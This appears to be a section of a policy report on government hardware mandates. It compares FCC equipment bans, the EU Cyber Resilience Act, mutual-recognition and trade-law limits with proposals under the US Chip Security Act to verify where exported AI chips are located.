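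The system was designed to prevent radio interference, but the FCC now also uses it for national security. It publishes a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk, and it refuses new authorisations for anything on the list. Congress and certain national security bodies decide what goes on the list, and the FCC can't add a company on its own. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes how far the ban has expanded.

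| FCC action | New devices that it stopped authorising |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and from three other Chinese companies for certain uses |
| October 2025 | Devices containing a listed company's transmitter module, if the module is itself on the list |
| December 2025 | Drones made abroad, with exceptions |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers made abroad, with exceptions |
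| July 2026, in force 13 October | Devices containing a listed company's digital components, if the FCC would ban the same device from that company |

The July rule covers any part that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second, which includes practically every modern processor. Nine days after the rule took effect, the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026)). Although HiSilicon had not applied for anything, the FCC restricted its chips by blocking finished products that other companies wanted to sell.

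These rules ban components, but the same procedure could require one, since an official can just as easily refuse a device for lacking a part. The FCC's legal authority to do so would be weaker, though. Congress ordered the 2022 ban in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021. For the component rule, the FCC also relied on its general powers over radio devices, and it chose the 9,000-cycle threshold partly because that is the lowest frequency at which it regulates interference. A court could well find that those powers don't cover a security feature unrelated to radio. Even with the support of the 2021 statute, the FCC lost part of a 2024 case because the court found its definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad.

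The government also trades market access for commitments from manufacturers. Makers of foreign-produced drones and routers can ask the Department of War or Homeland Security for an exemption, but Legal 500 reports that they must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. A government could similarly grant makers of other products market access in exchange for adding a security feature.

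Tying approval to a fixed design can block security updates, though. The FCC had to waive its rules, currently until 2029, so that makers could keep sending updates to drones and routers it had authorised before the new bans.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

To be sold in the European Union, almost any product with a data connection must meet the security requirements of the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Act covers hardware and software, including components sold separately, and applies to makers of any size, wherever they are based. Makers must assess the risks, design the product securely and normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They declare compliance by putting the CE mark on the product. They must keep the technical documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's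 Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

In the EU, importers and distributors must verify that a product complies before they offer it for sale. An importer that sells a product under its own brand, or substantially modifies one already on the market, takes on the manufacturer's duties. These rules give the authorities a local company to pursue when the factory is abroad.

The Act is largely a performance standard. For example, it requires protection against unauthorised access, but not a security chip. Makers of such chips, however, face stricter checks than makers of ordinary products, who can usually assess their own products. The annexes, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, sort the chips into three groups.

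| Category | Security chips it includes | How the maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Processors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security-related functions | Its own assessment if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers | An outside body or an EU security certificate |
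| Critical | Smartcards and similar devices, including secure elements (small chips that protect keys) | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

Putting a security chip into a larger product doesn't by itself move that product into the stricter category. If it did, makers would have a reason to leave the chip out.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in stages. Rules for the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, giving a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. A product sold before then has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

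The rules for old products improve on eCall's in two ways. EU product law treats each unit separately, so a maker can't keep selling new units of an old model under the old rules. The reporting duty also covers products already in use, which gives the authorities some information about them without requiring hardware to be replaced.

Makers of security chips still depend on technical standards. A document on iTeh, a standards website, describes work to define a secure element under the Act and to evaluate the chip separately from the application running on it. If such standards arrive late, makers of class I chips may have to pay outside bodies, which may be busy, for assessments they could otherwise have done themselves.

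### One approval for many countries

The FCC and the EU each control a single market, but carmakers sell in dozens, and separate tests in every country would be expensive. Under the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty on vehicle rules, a country that applies a particular UN Regulation must accept approvals that other participating countries grant under that Regulation, without further tests or paperwork (United Nations, 2016).

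Participating countries adopt a new regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A country can opt out of a regulation that the others adopt, or stop applying one after giving a year's notice. It can also keep its own rules, as long as it accepts UN approval as an alternative.

The Agreement therefore spreads a common standard but doesn't oblige any country to require the feature. A requirement has to come from national or EU law. The Agreement's reach is also limited, because neither China nor the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, has joined.

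Mutual recognition has a weakness, since a maker could take its product to the most lenient authority. A country that finds a faulty product must notify the authority that approved it. If the product fails the technical requirements, the approving authority generally has three months to get the fault corrected, or six with an extension, before it must withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban the product in the meantime. These powers help only if somebody checks products after approval.

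### Limits from trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also limits how member governments set product rules. They must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones, and their rules may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The agreement lists national security as one such aim. Members should generally use international standards where suitable, prefer performance requirements to design requirements, and give foreign makers reasonable time to adapt.

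A mandate that applies equally to every maker fits these rules fairly well. The American bans on foreign-made drones and routers are harder to defend because they depend on where the product was made. GATT, the main trade treaty, also has a security exception that members can invoke. It allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations.

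Governments disagree about who decides whether such an emergency exists. The United States says each country decides for itself. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Another panel ruled in 2022 that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify. The United States appealed to a body that had lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the ruling never became binding.

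In practice, WTO law is unlikely to stop a large country from imposing a hardware mandate for security reasons. Its trading partners are more likely to respond with rules of their own, though they have less excuse to do so if the mandate treats all makers alike. WTO law largely doesn't apply to private conditions such as the HDCP licence, because its duties fall mainly on governments.

### Where market-access rules leak

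How much incomplete adoption matters depends on the feature. If 2% of new cars lacked eCall, the system would lose roughly 2% of its benefit. But if 2% of receivers had not enforced the broadcast flag, their owners could have uploaded every programme for everyone else.

Direct online sales are a gap in enforcement, because customers can order from foreign sellers that inspectors will not visit. The FCC says that a campaign with the large online marketplaces led to the removal of over 4 million devices. Its July 2026 order makes marketplaces responsible for unauthorised devices that other companies sell through them, and generally requires them to show the FCC identification number of certified devices. Retail groups had argued that a marketplace doesn't offer a product for sale if it never owns it. The FCC replied that auctioneers and estate agents offer things for sale without owning them.

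The retailers have a better argument about enforcement. A marketplace can check whether an identification number exists, but across millions of listings it can't reliably tell whether the number belongs to the product pictured. A dishonest seller can copy the number from a legal device.

Used goods make this harder still. eBay told the FCC that 40% of its sales involve used or refurbished items. The FCC is considering removing the display rule's exceptions for used goods and small sellers. Even a ban on new authorisations leaves earlier products in circulation. The FCC did not revoke existing authorisations when it adopted its 2022 ban (FCC (2026)). Imports and sales of older equipment on the list continued until 16 July 2026, more than three and a half years later, and owners may still use what they have bought (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban expanded by FCC*).

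Exemptions usually have a good reason, but people can misuse them. FCC rules let a company import up to 4,000 unauthorised units of each model for testing and product development, so a company with ten models could import 40,000. The FCC has proposed a limit of 40 units per model for equipment on its list. Individuals may bring in three devices of certain kinds for their own use, and equipment imported exclusively for the US government is also exempt. The EU Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, aviation products and equipment for national security or defence, many of which have their own rules.

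A company that builds equipment for its own use can escape a rule that covers only sales. The EU Act covers products that a company makes available on the market in the course of business, so it generally doesn't apply to a machine that a company designs and runs only in its own building. The US statute on radio devices is broader because it also forbids manufacturing or using devices that break the FCC's rules. To cover own-use equipment, lawmakers need to regulate its manufacture, operation or connection, not just its sale.

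False or incomplete declarations are harder to detect because the paperwork looks normal. Applicants for FCC certification must declare that their equipment isn't on the Covered List. They may not know whether it is, since it also covers subsidiaries and affiliates, and nobody has published a complete list of those that make components. Huawei's 2023 filing did not mention HiSilicon, according to Legal 500. A listed company can also sell under an unfamiliar brand, and the FCC's database doesn't include devices that manufacturers self-declare as compliant.

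Independent testing helps only if the laboratory is honest. Laboratories in China do 82.3% of the testing for FCC authorisation, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). The FCC decided in October 2026 to stop recognising them from 1 December 2028, partly because it doubted the integrity of test results (Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026)). Manufacturers have about two years to find other laboratories, which will need to expand considerably. Products tested in China before the deadline keep their authorisation without a new test, so a false report could keep a product on the market for years.

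## How well do these precedents fit AI chips?

The closest current proposal to a hardware mandate for AI chips is the US Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop foreign buyers from passing controlled chips on to China. It would add a condition to a permission that sellers already need, much as the FCC does with equipment authorisation. But the condition would apply when a chip leaves the United States, whereas most of the precedents applied when a product entered a market or while it was in use. This difference largely determines who would have to comply.

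### From fitted hardware to a choice of methods

The bill has become less specific since Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to one year. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 keeps the one-year deadline but requires only a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

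*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the committee's version, notes that the Commerce Department would choose the method. The options include periodic inspections at the buyer's site and, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), legal attestations. An exporter might therefore comply by sending someone to count the chips or by signing a statement, without changing the chips. The bill is now a very open performance standard, and whether it becomes a hardware mandate depends on the Commerce Department.

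The original text identifies the products by their numbers on the US export control list, which cover advanced AI chips and computers containing them. It also includes any substantially similar later entries, so officials could change which products the law covers by revising the list.

The reporting duty has also changed. In 2025, a licence holder had to tell the government if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under a June 2026 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the final rule "may include" a duty to report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The first approach required no report if the licence holder received no such information. The second would also cover a chip that simply stops responding,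 which is much more useful against smugglers, but the Commerce Department could leave this duty out of the final rule.

The 2025 bill also ordered a one-year study of further mechanisms, including protection against tampering, checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The study had to cover the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. If the Secretary of Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, the department had two more years to require it. The department could therefore have mandated new hardware features about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress. In describing the committee's version, the Congressional Budget Office mentions reports to Congress on how effective the mechanisms are.

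The bill has a much stronger legal basis than the broadcast flag did, because Congress would name the products and the duty. The 2025 text also let the Commerce Department verify a chip's location and owner after export, so an owner abroad would find it hard to argue that the department's power ended with the sale.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The House committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, and by November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the final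 package, and that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Exporters are only part of the market

The main duty would fall on companies that export controlled chips. Others who make, sell or transfer such chips would only have to give the Commerce Department information on request, so a chip that goes from its maker to a data centre in Texas would not need a security mechanism.

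This leaves out most AI computing power. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of it since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At most 28% could fall under an export rule, and the true share is lower because some of that 28% consists of chips China made itself. If u is 0.28 and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the growth formula gives a covered share after three years of

0.28 × (1 − 2.6^(−3)) = 26%.

A rule that applied to every new chip in the world would reach 94% in the same time.

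Low coverage in the United States matters even if the only aim is to stop smuggling, because smugglers can buy chips without the feature there and ship them out illegally. Chipmakers might close this gap themselves, since making one version of a chip is usually simpler than making two. Features do spread to customers who didn't order them, as Ericsson's wiretap function did in Greece.

An export rule only partly covers chips that a company builds for its own use. It applies to one of Google's chips if the company sends it to its own data centre in another country, because the duty depends on the chip crossing the border, not on a change of owner. It doesn't apply while the chip stays in an American data centre.

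The bill handles used chips better than the television laws handled old sets. It covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip exported in 2025 would come under the rule if its owner resold it in 2029. The reseller would then have to add a mechanism or arrange inspections, though a dishonest one would keep the sale secret.

An export rule would not bind Chinese designers such as Huawei the way the television laws bound Japanese manufacturers, who had to comply to sell to Americans. When an American chip and a Huawei chip compete for a buyer in a third country, only the American one would need a tracking mechanism. A condition on chips sold or operated in the United States would bind every foreign designer that wanted to sell there, and it would cover the 72%, but it wouldn't affect Huawei's sales in China.

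### How delay limits distance

Of the methods the bill allows, a timed reply depends most directly on the chip itself. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, much as a TPM does in attestation. The server then measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2,

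with times in milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds, with nothing subtracted for processing, puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

CNAS's limit of 1,500 km for the same delay is based on signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This limit is safer against a determined opponent, because signals travel faster over radio links than through ordinary fibre. Subtracting processing time is also risky. If the server allows the chip 2 milliseconds to sign, and someone finds a way to sign almost instantly, the chip can be up to 200 km further away than calculated.

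The owner of a chip in the wrong place can't make its reply arrive sooner. He can add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Placing a relay near the server doesn't help either, because the random number still has to travel to the chip and back.

A Malaysian data centre just across the strait from Singapore might answer a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. Its chips would then be at most 400 km from the server if the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, or 600 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The check therefore rules out China, which is what an export official wants to know, but it doesn't show which building the chips are in.

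It works less well close to China. Hanoi, for example, is only about 130 km from the border. A server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.3 milliseconds, or within 0.9 by the stricter limit. Switches and indirect cable routes could easily add more delay than that, so an honest owner would often fail. The operator could put a server inside or next to the data centre, but would then have to make sure nobody moved the server.

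### What a timely reply leaves open

A prompt, correctly signed reply shows that the chip's key is near the server, but this establishes the chip's location only if the key has never left the chip. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a small device in Malaysia that answers the server while the chip runs in China.

With HDCP, 40 related keys were enough to break the whole system. If each AI chip has an independent key, an attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. In a hypothetical example, an attack that works on any chip costs $2 million to develop, which adds $200 per chip if smugglers use it on 10,000 chips. An attack that needs $20,000 of laboratory work per chip would add more than half the H100's release price to each one. Smugglers could afford the first attack but probably not the second, so designers should aim to make attacks expensive to repeat.

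A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a firewall that blocks the signal. Many data centres isolate their machines from the internet for good reasons. Regulators would accuse many honest owners if they treated every chip that didn't reply as smuggled, but ignoring missing replies would make it easy for smugglers to escape detection.

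The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those chips would pass every location check. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing, which matters to anyone who wants to use the same hardware to enforce rules on AI development.

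Finally, finding a smuggled chip doesn't get it back. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would let the government locate a chip but not switch it off. The government would have to penalise whoever diverted the chip, or count the diversion against the exporter's next licence application.

Inspections avoid some of these problems, and they don't need many people if they are random. If a buyer has diverted 5% of its chips and an inspector checks 60 serial numbers drawn at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

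1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

The buyer must not know the date of an inspection in advance. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. The Congressional Budget Office expects the whole law to need the equivalent of ten more full-time officials, who would also write the rules, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. They could not inspect many data centres themselves, so companies would have to do much of the checking. Companies' own declarations can be unreliable. In the case of the American truck recorder, vendors certified devices that helped drivers cheat.

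### AI chips beside the earlier products

The precedents fit AI chips well on some points and badly on others.

| Point | AI chips | Nearest precedent | Effect on a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of designers | Five large ones, with Nvidia supplying about two thirds of computing power | TPMs in Intel and AMD processors | Easier to introduce, but each firm has more power to resist |
| Price | $34,000 for an H100 at release | Digital tuners in large televisions | Parts add little to the price, but defeating the feature pays better |
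| Growth of the stock | About 2.6-fold a year | None; phones came closest because people replaced them quickly | New chips soon outnumber old ones |
| Owner's interest | Some owners gain by defeating the feature | Tachographs and HDCP | Needs tamper resistance and inspection |
| Own use | Google and others run chips they designed | No close precedent | Rules about sales miss these chips |
| Makers out of reach | Huawei, Cambricon | TPMs in China | Rivals can sell chips without the feature |

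The clearest advantage with AI chips is that few companies design them. An authority could meet with all of them together, whereas the American trucking regulator had to deal with hundreds of recorders. Most designers also depend on TSMC, so a condition on manufacturing could cover chips that are never sold. Such a condition would need Taiwan's cooperation or American pressure on TSMC.

Concentration also gives Nvidia political power. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got an earlier chip measure removed from the defence bill. PC makers similarly got Microsoft to drop its first TPM 2.0 requirement. No single company among the makers of eCall parts or the television companies ever supplied two thirds of the market.

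When chips sell for high prices, customers' reactions matter much more to a chipmaker than the cost of an inexpensive feature. Suppose a location feature costs $20 per chip and Nvidia earns $20,000 on each chip (both figures are invented). By the rule for HDCP in the previous section, adding the feature pays if leaving it out would lose Nvidia more than 0.1% of its buyers. But if adding it drives away more than 0.1% of buyers, the lost sales cost Nvidia more than the feature does.

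Growth helps most if the rule starts soon. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, Congress passes the bill in December 2026, and the Commerce Department takes the full year to write its rule, the stock exempt from the duty would be about 6.8 times (2.6²) all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. Even if every new chip then had the feature, the exempt stock would make up 6% of the total three years later, a small share of a much larger total. The change from 180 days to one year alone increases the exempt stock by about 60%.

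The tachograph is the best guide to what happens when owners may gain by defeating a required device. Drivers cheated despite certified recorders, seals and inspections. A haulier might earn about a hundred euros from a falsified day, while a smuggler can make thousands on a single chip. But most AI chips sit in large data centres with few owners, and inspectors can find these more easily than one lorry among millions.

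### How strong is the evidence of smuggling?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say existing controls fail because nobody checks where a chip goes after delivery. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that their chips would not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). Supporters point to criminal cases over chips worth billions, according to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also cites a congressional report on the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

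A more recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A working location check could have shown within days whether chips had left their approved site, though it would not have shown who was renting them.

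Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI's estimate of total diversion, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, is hard to reconcile with that claim. At the H100's release price, these chips would be worth roughly $10 billion to $54 billion, although newer models provide the same computing power for less. They disagree partly because Nvidia referred to known cases, while Epoch AI tried to estimate the total. The wide range also shows how little anyone knows about the total, which is an argument for some kind of check.

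### Is it feasible, and at what cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

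Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use the software so that the US government could audit chip locations. This is a private mandate, like those from Microsoft and the HDCP licensor, but it comes from the chip's maker and covers only some of its customers.

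Television makers made a similar claim about quieter UHF tuners, and an FCC commissioner rejected it about two years after the makers had won in court. An industry's claim that something is infeasible deserves scrutiny, especially when the industry would have to pay for it. But Nvidia's software does not prove that the bill's harder aims are feasible, because a tool that locates chips for cooperative customers may fail against an owner who has copied the keys.

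Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost per chip. The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill's private mandates would cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty to supply information. It leaves out the cost of the mechanism itself because conditions for getting an export licence don't count as mandates under the law that governs such estimates. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals were the cheapest of the permitted methods. That seems plausible, since a server can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling to them.

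An error of about $100 in the price of a part mattered a lot in the digital tuner dispute. It would hardly matter for an AI chip, but lost sales could matter a great deal.

### Would foreign buyers turn to Huawei?

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a congressman who voted for the 1998 defence bill, warns against repeating what that law did when it put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. The article points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

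The satellite case is the strongest precedent against an export rule, because customers left a supplier to escape American conditions. The nine mandates had less of this problem, since manufacturers could not sell in the market at all without the feature. But the Huawei figures are weak evidence about the effects of location checks. They come from China, where US controls had kept out Nvidia's best chips, so they mainly show what happens when a supplier can't sell. Huawei's limited access to advanced manufacturing also restricts how many chips it can offer elsewhere.

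Buyers may also accept a location check if they get something in return. The 2025 text expressed the hope that security mechanisms would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian company may prefer to accept a check and get chips in weeks rather than wait months for a licence. This would give the feature a commercial value, as films did for HDCP. But the 2025 text required only recommendations on such flexibility, so buyers would depend on the Commerce Department choosing to grant it.

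### The dispute over backdoors

China raised the question of trust two months after the bill's introduction. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no proof that the H20 had either function.

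Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding any, saying that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them too. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. When the bill's supporters confidently said that chips could already report their location, they made it harder for Nvidia to reassure Chinese customers.

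"Backdoor" covers functions with very different risks. A chip that sends a signed reply to a timed query reveals its rough location. A wiretap function copies private communications, which is why intruders wanted the one in Athens. A remote off switch could let an attacker stop an entire data centre. The Athens case is therefore strong evidence against adding an off switch or a function that reads a customer's data, and weaker evidence against a signed reply. But even a signed reply needs firmware that accepts messages from outside, and any such firmware can have flaws.

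Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill in 2027. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. The requirement would cover chips that their designers keep, at home as well as abroad, because it applies to use. It would also make the licensing system an obvious target. The owner of an expensive chip would want at least as much protection from revocation as HDCP's licence gives the owner of a television.

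A denial can't settle such suspicions, because outsiders can't fully inspect Nvidia's chips and firmware. Openness can help, and it seems to have helped win China's approval of TPM 2.0. But China also stood to benefit from TPMs, which mainly protect their owners' data. It would gain nothing from a location check meant to keep chips out of China, however open the design. A published design is more likely to persuade buyers in countries such as Malaysia or India, who could have experts confirm that the chip reports only its location.

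### What exists and what needs new silicon

The mechanisms that people propose for AI chips range from software already in use to designs that exist only on paper.

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Main weakness or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and inventories | Possible now | Staff, access and advance warning |
| Location software | Nvidia requires it from some foreign cloud providers | Depends on how well it resists the operator |
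| Timed replies | Nvidia reportedly considers them feasible | Servers near the chips, and keys that owners can't extract |
| Checks on what a chip computes | Counters exist in the H100, but no working governance system | Proving that the counts are true and complete |
| Licence to operate | Foster plans a bill for 2027 | Secure licensing, and hardware that enforces it against the owner |
| Second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | A published design | New hardware, and an unknown loss of performance |

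Software has a large advantage over the television tuner and the V-chip because it can be added to chips already in use. The FCC's rule on the vertical location of 911 callers similarly required carriers to offer the software for existing phones that could run it. If the Commerce Department accepted location software, much of the installed base could get it within months, though owners who had already smuggled their chips would decline the update.

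A check that has to work against the chip's own owner requires new silicon, and CNAS expected that securing the hardware could take up to four years. The Commerce Department therefore faces the same choice the EU faced with eCall. It can require what works today and accept that skilled smugglers will defeat some of it, or wait for better hardware while millions of chips ship without any check. The 2025 text avoided this choice by requiring basic location verification first and allowing stronger mechanisms later. The EU did the same with tachographs, replacing one generation of recorders with the next, which was possible only because inspectors regularly saw the vehicles.
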